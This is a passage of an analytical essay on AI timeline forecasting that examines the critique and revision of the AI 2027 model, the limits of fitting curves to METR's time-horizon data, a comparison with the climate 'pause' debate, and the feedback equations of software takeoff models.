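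The definition removes titotal's paradox. But the coder has to be able to recognise success, which may be most of the difficulty on a project lasting decades. The argument also doesn't establish when horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially. That could happen only after years of exponential growth, when AIs are close to beating people at everything. The AI Futures Project grants that this is conceivable, but its best guess is that the change would show earlier.

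METR could check one consequence of that guess. If AIs are gaining on people fastest at long tasks, the S-shaped curve that METR fits to each AI's results should become flatter, with success falling more gradually as tasks get longer. In August 2026 Lifland told AXRP that he expected this to happen eventually but it did not seem to be happening yet. By then he had raised his weight on superexponential growth from 45% to about 90%.

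### The exponential case and the failed backcast

The model also assumed that AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. It applied this speed-up to every run, even in its "exponential" case, so those runs were also superexponential in calendar time. A reader of the write-up could easily have thought that nearly half of the forecast just continued METR's trend, as Titotal did at first. The forecasters say they meant exponential growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. They have added a qualification to the write-up.

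The formula for the speed-up also contained a mistake. The code calculated the speed of research on algorithms as

V = m0 · (m1/m0)^(p/P)

where m0 is the speed at the start of the simulation, m1 is the speed once the superhuman coder arrives, p is the progress made so far and P is the total progress needed. A value of one was supposed to mean research without AI help. Lifland's central values were 1.1 for m0 and 8.5 for m1, so halfway to the milestone research would be going about three times as fast as it would without AI.

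Titotal ran this formula backwards by making p negative, which the forecasters had not done. This gave a research speed of about 0.6 in 2022, as if early AI coding tools had made researchers much slower. In the write-up, however, Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

Lifland had meant to interpolate the part of the speed above one:

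V = 1 + (m0 − 1) · ((m1 − 1)/(m0 − 1))^(p/P)

In this version, the speed never drops below one, however far back the curve is extended, and halfway to the milestone it is 1.87 instead of 3.06. This correction alone delays the median arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months.

Climate modellers normally run a hindcast before publishing, and here a very simple one would have been enough to reveal the bug. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it would have found the bug if it had tested how the model backcast.

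With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matches past time horizons much better than titotal's graphs showed, while the exponential one does worse on the earliest AIs. The forecasters attribute the good match largely to luck. They also checked the corrected speed-ups against estimates for older AIs and found reasonable agreement, but those estimates were guesses by six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. Both the curve and the estimates rest on judgment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with thermometer records.

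### RE-Bench and the published graph

The forecasters preferred a second method, which they said depended less on the shape of the curve. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering in machine learning, to estimate when AIs would match the best human. They then allowed time for the time horizon to grow, and added several further delays for the skills that a real superhuman coder would need. By titotal's count, the time-horizon step still accounted for about 18 months in the central case, compared with 24.5 months for the further delays.

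An S-shaped curve has a ceiling, and it is very hard to estimate that ceiling using only data from the curve's lower half. The forecasters assumed a ceiling of 2.0, a third above the 1.5 they took as the best human's score. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve put AIs almost at their maximum already. Titotal didn't believe that result, but it shows how much the curve depended on the assumed ceiling. The forecasters had a reasonable case for assuming one, since people had already scored above the ceiling from the unconstrained fit.

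The larger problem was that the simulation never used the fit. It used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The fit's 80% range was early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

Titotal also made a mistake here, overlooking a table in the RE-Bench section that listed these hand-set dates. The essay at first said that the write-up had left them out, and called this a falsehood. Titotal corrected the essay and apologised, but maintained that readers would have assumed the fit fed into the simulation. The AI Futures Project disagrees, because the dates were directly below the fit and differed between forecasters. It has added a sentence to make this clearer, and it basically accepts that the RE-Bench step had no point. The step was there mostly because the project had run short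 of time.

The graph that most people saw also had problems. *AI 2027* showed METR's data with a rising curve through them and a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. Titotal noticed that the doublings on the graph didn't shrink by a constant fraction, and Lifland confirmed that the curve, a rough illustration, hadn't come from the model. The graph also left out the two oldest AIs and placed the newest at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, had presented a version of the graph as *AI 2027*'s prediction, and Kokotajlo had posted that new data seemed consistent with it.

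Months later, the forecasters found that the code behind the graph also had a bug. They apologised and published a corrected version showing real model runs beside the original curve. They point out that the original curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run, so a correct plot would have made new AIs look like better support for the model. That is a fair defence against the suspicion that they had picked a flattering curve, but anyone who had been checking new AIs against the graph was still mistaken in thinking that this tested the model.

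### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

The project had offered to pay for useful criticism, and it gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing all the problems they had found, along with a few smaller ones the forecasters noticed themselves, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

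The AI Futures Project calls this sort of change normal in a young field and rejects the word "bad" in titotal's title. But the corrections nearly doubled the predicted wait, from 28 months after publication to 55, which is a large change for a model that people were citing in arguments about what to do within two years. Even so, a 30% chance by the end of 2027 would have justified most of the same concern.

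The two sides disagree more deeply about numbers that nobody can measure. Titotal wants a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks this one had neither. METR's graph had 11 data points at the time, and the full model had at least nine parameters. Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and advised people to make plans that would still work if they turned out to be badly wrong about AI.

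Lifland replies that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on what lawyers will be doing in ten years, whether or not they attach a probability to it. A model with guessed parameters at least lets other people see the guesses and change them. If the forecasters had left out a factor because they had no data on it, they would still have adjusted for it in their heads, where nobody could check the adjustment.

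This is a good defence of using judgment but a poor one of α, because a forecaster who is guessing should give the guess a range. The defence also works only if readers know which numbers are guesses. The German climate modellers who tuned the clouds in their model to match past warming said so in their paper. The *AI 2027* website called the scenario a best guess and compared the exercise to a war game. The timeline write-up had no such warning at first, but it now includes a statement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

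The scenario's date came before its timeline and takeoff models, which served mainly to explain the forecasters' reasoning. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that moving the events by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. A flaw in the curve therefore does not refute the original reasons for choosing 2027, but people who believed the date because of the modelling had less reason to believe it than they thought.

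### How the model changed afterwards

Lifland's first revision was public by 8 June 2025, before titotal's essay came out. It gave α a range of values and raised the chance of superexponential growth at some point to about 90%. In many runs, the horizon grew exponentially until it reached a randomly chosen length, after which the doubling times started to shorten. Titotal found this delay bizarre and saw no justification for it, but it is closer than the original curve to Lifland's stated view, which is that most of the effect will begin with tasks that take weeks or months. The published critique can't have caused this revision, though titotal had been writing to the team about errors for some weeks, which may have had some influence.

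The rebuilt model of December 2025, with its delay of three to five years, is a more complicated case. The size of the delay depends on which of the old curves one compares it with. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year version, which compares the two models with superexponential growth in both:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before the superhuman coder. The old model had ignored the way that software research gets harder as it goes on, and it had overestimated how useful intermediate AIs would be.
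- About one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which the old model had left out.
- About one year came from new parameter values, mostly for the time horizon. Slower progress than expected on 80% horizons accounted for 0.6 years of this.

The bug titotal found belongs to the first item. It explains half of the overestimate of intermediate AIs, which is itself only part of the two years, so it directly accounts for less than a year of the five. The critique had a clearer effect on how the forecasters work. They dropped RE-Bench, used backcasts to build the new model, started its simulation in 2012 so that every run includes the past, and put the model on a website where anyone can change the parameters.

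They kept the superexponential curve, which had been titotal's main target, and it still had a large effect on the forecast. When Kokotajlo replaced it with a pure exponential and left his other settings alone, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

In August 2026 the forecasters gave most of their weight to coding uplift instead, because it was uncertain what horizon an Automated Coder would need and because people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which could produce vastly different dates. Titotal had raised the second problem a year earlier. But Kokotajlo had already written in December, in the AI Futures Project's announcement of the rebuilt model, that uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if they had the data. The change is consistent with Titotal's critique, but there is no good evidence that the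 critique caused it.

The change makes the shape of the curve matter much less, because far fewer doublings remain. Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were that AI doubled the speed of coding, that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months. The same assumption had cut the wait from 73 months to 37 for the time horizon in April 2025, which had to go from 15 minutes to ten years. But uplift is harder to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the present, while a survey of Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4.

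## Fitting curves to a short record

Titotal's essay also raised a problem for anyone who extends METR's graph, whichever curve they prefer. Two curves that titotal fitted to METR's 11 points illustrate it. One had the same form as *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve but took its numbers from the fit: a first doubling of 4.6 months, with each later doubling 8.4% shorter. The other accelerates more gently, and its equation amounts to

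H(t) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

where t is the number of years since early 2025. Both have three free parameters, and titotal found almost no difference in how well they fit. But the superexponential curve reaches infinity before 2030, when the other is at about four working months.

Titotal then drew six curves under the heading "Six stories that fit the data". The table gives the dates when the curves reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for a superhuman coder.

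| Story | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, starting from the fast pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| The gently accelerating curve above | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
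| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Titotal endorsed none of these curves, and some of them fit only if one ignores the oldest AIs. The excuses for doing so are plausible, though, and 11 data points are too few to show they are wrong.

The last story is especially hard to test. A curve that rises exponentially and then levels off is a sigmoid, and the standard version is

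H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and m is the date of the turning point, when the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before m, this is almost exactly L·e^(−km)·e^(kt), a plain exponential. Early data therefore determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L and m separately. A forecaster can double the ceiling, move the turning point one doubling time later, and get nearly the same early curve. Even at the turning point, the sigmoid is only a factor of two below the exponential it started on, and METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting a sigmoid: tiny changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

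### A turning point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 AIs that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error, with horizons measured in minutes, and its turning point was 6 June 2025. This contradicted METR's researchers, who had reported that a sigmoid would not turn until far in the future.

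The three researchers don't give a ceiling, but one can estimate it from the curve's turning point in early June 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists o3, from April 2025, at 94 minutes under the original method, and Grok 4, from July, at 109. The curve must therefore have been at a little over 100 minutes at the turning point, and the ceiling is twice that, or about three and a half hours.

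At least one AI had probably passed that ceiling before the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026. In December, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 AIs, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The error bars ran from under two hours to over twenty, so this estimate didn't refute the sigmoid by itself. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, which it now puts at about 12 hours. By November 2026, the best AIs could finish week-long tasks, which are more than ten times as long as the implied ceiling.

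Much of the sigmoid's apparent advantage came from how Ge and colleagues measured error. A 50% error in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon adds roughly a thousand times as much squared error as a 50% error in GPT-4's, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is about 32 times longer. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last year of AIs. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every AI. Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they fitted their curve to minimise that error and METR did not. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

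The same mistake had already produced the opposite conclusion. In 2025 an online post reported that a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, fitted METR's data much better than an exponential did. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the raw horizons: 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. A reader reran the code with both curves fitted to the raw horizons, and the exponential's error fell to 0.11. With both fitted to logarithms, the exponential fitted better by an even wider margin. The author acknowledged the error and corrected the post.

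Ge and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on their single sigmoid. They suggest that AI progress comes from a series of technologies that each rise and level off, and that their effects multiply. In their account, larger language models drove the early gains, and companies added training in step-by-step reasoning from September 2024. Fitting one sigmoid to each puts the turning points at November 2024 and June 2026. If each new technology takes off while the previous one is flattening, the product can look exponential for years, until new technologies stop arriving.

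This is a reasonable account of how the trend could end, but it doesn't help much in predicting when. The researchers leave the odds of another breakthrough to people who know the field better. Their two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Actual horizons haven't flattened so far. Continuing METR's original seven-month trend from o3 gives a horizon of about 12 hours for November 2026, and the best AIs were well above that.

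The researchers wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They repeat this in the abstract of the conference version, but that version's title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, claims much more than their evidence supports.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

Jonas Moss made a more careful comparison in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss treated METR's tasks like exam questions and the AIs like students, estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI together. Unlike METR's own method, this allows tasks that take people the same time to differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, and they predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well. The table gives the 95% ranges for when each shape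 reaches two horizons at 50% success. The longer horizon, 125 years, is a threshold Moss associates with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder.

| Growth of ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
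| Power law (superexponential as fitted) | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Excluding the curve that levels off, the average dates differ by ten months for month-long tasks and 31 months for 125-year tasks. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Fitting it barely changed the date Moss had assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

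As Moss warns, these ranges are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human completion times. More data will help only if METR can keep measuring on the same scale.

Someone who can't identify the curve still needs a default assumption. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, proposes one in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that this will happen just when someone analyses it. Official forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it continued. Alexander puts Ge and colleagues' sigmoid first in a list of such mistakes.

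Alexander's default is Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version Alexander uses, the chance that a trend of age T changes within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

Dating the trend from 2019 gives T = 7 years and a 22% chance of a change within two years. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on the start date chosen. Dating the trend from the speed-up of 2024 makes T about two years and raises the chance to 50%. The rule also covers changes in either direction, so it is equally an argument against assuming that superexponential growth is about to begin and against assuming a plateau.

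Alexander thinks that anyone who says AI will never reach a dangerous level should either model the causes of progress or explain why they reject Lindy's Law as the default. That is a good reply to someone confident of a plateau. But Titotal claims only that nobody can tell which curve is right, and Lindy's Law doesn't refute that.

### What METR's points measure

All these fits start from METR's time horizons, which are themselves estimates. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Drew Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's graph with the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air that begins in 1958. The Keeling Curve shows a physical quantity, while a time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to do them and which statistical model METR used.

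In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's test tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score the result. AIs did worse on METR's messier tasks, and in a follow-up, their performance dropped substantially when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In METR's note on limitations, Thomas Kwa adds that most month-long jobs involve working with other people, while none of the test tasks do. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

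Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers, and that METR has been "less upfront" about this. The sample is thin, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. But METR itself published that figure in January 2026, the same month as Witkin's article.

The suite has also become too easy. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even in 2025, when the best AIs had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. One reply was that the trend covers six years and also appears in other datasets.

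METR published a check on this in March 2026, in a note by Alexander Barry on its statistical choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks changed most AIs' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to a little over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an AI's repeated attempts at a task were independent, it would pass all or fail all of them about 60% of the time. The real figure is 83%, so a fifth or sixth attempt usually adds little to what METR already knew.

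Barry also found that METR's S-shaped success curve can give an AI a shorter 50% horizon when its results improve. The curve requires near-certain success on very short tasks, so when an AI occasionally fails an easy one, the whole curve becomes flatter and its 50% point moves towards longer tasks. When Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

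### Level and slope

These problems affect a forecast differently. If METR has overstated every horizon by the same factor, its trend line is too high but its doubling time is still right. Halving all the horizons would delay each milestone by one doubling time, about four months at the recent pace. An error that grows over time changes the doubling time, which shifts distant milestones much more.

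| Objection | What it changes | Known size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top engineers would be faster than METR's testers | Level | Unknown |
| METR averages human times with the geometric mean | Level | The ordinary mean would be about 25% higher |
| Real work is messier than the tasks | Level, unless the gap is growing | Unknown |
| Another success curve fits as well | Slope, slightly | Up to 35% off recent AIs' 50% horizons |
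| METR probably overestimates its longest tasks | Slope | Perhaps 25–40% off Opus 4.6's horizon, with little effect before Opus 4.5 |
| The result depends on the choice of tasks | Both | The new suite cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 |
| Companies train AIs on tasks that a program can score | Slope, if the effect is growing | Unknown |

The dispute over 80% horizons is mainly about how long they are. Moss calculated that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because a few very hard tasks pull down the success rate at any given length. METR staff replied that Moss had misunderstood their method, and Moss conceded the point but kept the lower estimate. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons twice as long as METR's. An 80% horizon deserves little weight when competent people differ this much. Yet switching to Moss's stricter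 definition delays the projected arrival of month-long tasks by only 11 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the straight line.

The slope can also tolerate a fair amount of error. METR puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours, a doubling every 4.5 months. When Barry left out the public tasks and corrected for noise in the task lengths, one version of the model put Opus 4.6 at 5 hours 9 minutes. If GPT-4's figure stays the same, the doubling time becomes 5.4 months. That is still exponential growth, and faster than METR's original estimate of seven months.

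Changes in the slope are harder to be sure about. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that, because people haven't completed most of the long tasks under timed conditions, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. This matters for superexponential forecasts, because the apparent speed-up comes from the AIs whose horizons are hardest to measure.

Defining the time horizon differently can also change the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than people, instead of using METR's 50% threshold. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. But it is the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one, and that length can grow towards infinity as the two curves get closer. Some of the faster growth therefore comes from the definition.

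Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AIs, so raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The horizons of GPT-4-era AIs rose through this range, which overstates how much those AIs improved. The two statisticians do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks and most of the forecasts apply.

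The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, shows progress as a nearly straight line, while METR's time-horizon graph curves sharply upwards. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that these are essentially the same picture in different units. That is a good reason to distrust claims that AI itself is improving exponentially. Forecasters can still use the horizon trend to predict when AIs will do month-long tasks, as long as the tasks are the right ones.

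### The "pause" in global warming

Contrarians have drawn a much stronger conclusion from a short stretch of the temperature record. In 2006 the geologist Bob Carter wrote in Britain's *Telegraph* that global warming had stopped in 1998. That year was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures around the world. Others repeated his claim, and "the pause" became one of the most common arguments against climate models.

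A trend line that starts with an unusually hot year will be flatter than one that starts a little earlier. The IPCC's 2013 report gave the warming rate for four overlapping 15-year periods:

| Start of period | Warming per decade |
| --- | --- |
| 1995 | 0.13°C |
| 1996 | 0.14°C |
| 1997 | 0.07°C |
| 1998 | 0.05°C |

The average rate since 1951 was 0.12°C per decade. Starting in 1998 instead of 1996 removes nearly two-thirds of the warming.

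In regular posts on Watts Up With That?, the British contrarian Christopher Monckton calculated how far back one could start in a satellite temperature record and still find no warming up to the present. By late 2015, he could go back more than 18 years. He explained the calculation openly, but it amounts to searching for the start date that gives the longest pause. A noisy series can contain long flat stretches even if the underlying trend never changes.

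A change-point test avoids this by estimating from the whole record when the trend changed, if it changed at all. *Change points of global temperature* (Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell, 2015) applied such a test to four temperature records and found changes in the early twentieth century, around 1940 and around 1970, but no detectable change after that. *Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) explained why simpler tests had misled people. The usual significance test assumes that the analyst chose the period before looking at the data. Also, a separate line fitted from 1998 starts well above the end of the earlier trend line, so the warming missing from its slope appears as a sudden jump between the two lines.

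Failing to detect a slowdown doesn't prove there wasn't one. The IPCC acknowledged that 111 of 114 model simulations showed faster surface warming than was observed between 1998 and 2012. Some mainstream climate scientists, including Fyfe and colleagues (2016) in *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*, argued that warming had temporarily slowed, partly because of natural changes in the Pacific. Contrarians went beyond this legitimate science by treating a temporary slowdown as evidence that greenhouse warming had stopped or that the models were worthless.

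Part of the discrepancy arose because the main British temperature record had few readings from the Arctic, which was warming faster than the rest of the world. Cowtan and Way (2014), in *Coverage bias in the HadCRUT4 temperature series*, filled in the gaps and found that the trend since 1997 was two and a half times as steep as in the original record. As with METR's longest tasks, the measurements were weakest where change was fastest, so the error affected the trend.

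Climate statisticians have applied the same standard to claims that warming is speeding up. After the record heat of 2023, *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu et al., 2024) found no clear change in the warming rate in most records since the 1970s. The rate would have had to rise by at least 55% for the test to detect it. *Global Warming has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2025) then removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, and found faster warming after about 2015. This was possible because scientists measure those influences separately. AI forecasters have no similar measurements for the luck and timing of individual releases.

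### Start dates in the AI record

The choice of start date matters at least as much for AI. METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, each for a different start date. The last column applies each doubling time to the update's 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5.

| Trend begins | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
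| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

Someone who wants an early takeoff date can start the fit in 2024, just as someone who wanted a pause in warming could start in 1998. The 2024 start is easier to defend because companies began releasing reasoning models that year, which gave a reason to expect a change. That explanation still needs to be tested, and the 89-day figure is the least certain of the three because it relies on the few AIs released since 2024.

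Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the closest thing to a change-point study for AI. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to the earlier part of each record and scored them on the later part, which is a stricter test than scoring them on the data used to fit them. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures, including METR's horizons. Across those three, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

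That description allows a jump between the lines, as the 1998 trend did. Jumps make more sense for AI, because a company can release a new kind of AI in a day, while the Earth's surface doesn't move to a permanently higher temperature overnight. Still, several accelerating curves fit each measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no speed-up. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where AIs can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

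The claim that AI progress has sped up since 2023 is therefore much better supported than the claim that warming stopped in 1998. But predictions of the AI curve's future path are much weaker than climate projections, which don't depend on extending past readings.

### Who disclosed the limits

METR disclosed most of the weaknesses in its own data. In its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR said that its suite had too few long tasks to support a firm upper limit, and that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was slightly below that of an earlier model. Kwa wrote that the same AI's true horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and Barry published a list of other choices that might be inflating them. METR's data and code are public, so Moss, Ge and colleagues,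 and Nguyen and Fithian could check its work. Kwa complains that many readers treat the horizons as more precise than METR does.

The critics were also mostly open about the weaknesses in their own work. Ge and colleagues listed the unfair comparison of errors among their limitations, and Moss acknowledged the overly narrow ranges in the opening summary.

In the climate case, too, the scientists under attack had published the main caveats. The IPCC's 2013 summary for governments warned that short trends are "very sensitive to the beginning and end dates", and the table of 15-year trends above comes from the same document. People promoting the pause could have quoted either. Monckton's pause disappeared in early 2016, when another strong El Niño raised temperatures so much that no start date would produce a pause. He began counting a new pause a few years later.

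## How strong the feedback is

A forecaster who extends a past trend must still decide what happens once AI does the research. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and the forecast depends on the strength of this feedback. Climate models also contain feedbacks, such as when warming adds water vapour to the air and the vapour causes more warming. In both fields, a small change in the strength of the feedback changes the result a lot, and no instrument measures that strength directly.

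### The takeoff loop

Takeoff modellers usually start from an equation that economists use for technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company's AIs can do with a fixed amount of computing power. R is research effort, and λ sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, A^(−β)·R^λ. If β is positive and effort stays the same, growth slows as software improves, because the easy ideas run out.

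While people do the research, R depends mostly on hiring. Once AI does it, better software amounts to more or better researchers, and the simplest assumption is that R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now A^(λ−β), which increases over time if λ is greater than β. Modellers write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

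Suppose β is 1, so that r equals λ. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 17 months with r at 1.2 and five years with r at 0.8. With r at 1.2, the equation's solution also reaches infinity after 23 months, so the equation can hold only until software approaches some limit.

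Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. If effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows r times as fast, so r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. But it is hard to decide what counts as effort. If software doubles every eight months and effort every twelve, r is 1.5. If someone instead measures effort by spending on computing power, and that doubles every six months, the same software data give an r of 0.75.

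Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the best-known estimate in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their median for r when AI takes over the research is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They based an initial figure on past software progress and raised it because better software makes AIs smarter as well as cheaper to run. They then lowered it because research also needs computing power, which better software doesn't supply. Their simulations, which let r fall as software nears its limits, give about a 60% chance that AI compresses more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten.

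That range for r is very wide. If β is 1, each doubling would take one and a half times as long as the one before it when r is at the bottom of the range, and a sixth as long when r is at the top.

The data behind such estimates come from narrow fields. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with large uncertainties. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill argue in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that more data of this kind won't settle the question. AI companies hired researchers and bought computing power at the same time, so we can't tell from the record what the extra researchers would have achieved without the extra computing power. Ho and Whitfill would rather vary one while holding the other fixed, for example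 by giving research teams much less computing power and measuring how much their work slows. The experiment would cost a large AI company little relative to the stakes.

### What could weaken the loop

Critics of takeoff models often point out that ideas get harder to find. The equation already includes this as β, so the objection matters only if β is large enough. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping up the historical growth in chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Yet chips improved so quickly that the paper's figures imply an r of about 5 for chips, compared with about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. The chip figure supports those who expect a takeoff and the economy-wide figure supports sceptics, but neither is strong evidence about AI software.

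The shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious problem. Let L be research labour and K the computing power available for experiments, and suppose that they matter equally:

R = √(K·L)

AI increases L but not K, so research effort rises only with the square root of A. The r that matters for takeoff is therefore half of λ/β. An apparent r of 1.2 becomes 0.6, which is below 1, so the feedback loop fades. Davidson and Houlden had to adjust their estimate downward for this reason.

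Even the square root may be too generous, because it lets enough labour make up for any shortage of computing power. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1 and the two inputs start out equally important, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

2^(σ/(1−σ))

The ceiling is a factor of 2 when σ is 0.5 and a factor of 16 when σ is 0.8. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or above.

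Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic method gave 2.58, which would mean labour easily replaces computing power. When they allowed for experiments getting more expensive as the best AIs get larger, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean labour can't replace computing power at all. The first estimate supports a fast takeoff and the second nearly rules it out, but the data are too limited to choose between them.

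Davidson replies that very capable AIs would get more out of each experiment by designing it better, running it at a smaller scale or stopping it early. In the AI Futures Project's account of its model, Lifland makes the related argument that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Both points are plausible, but neither gives a number for σ.

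Retraining also causes delay. A better training method speeds up AI research only after a company has used it to train a new AI, which can take months. If software is doubling every few weeks, the AIs doing the research will be several doublings out of date. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, but those gains then can't also make the next AI more capable. Davidson has concluded that retraining would slow a takeoff without preventing it. The AI Futures Project left retraining out of its model until August 2026, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

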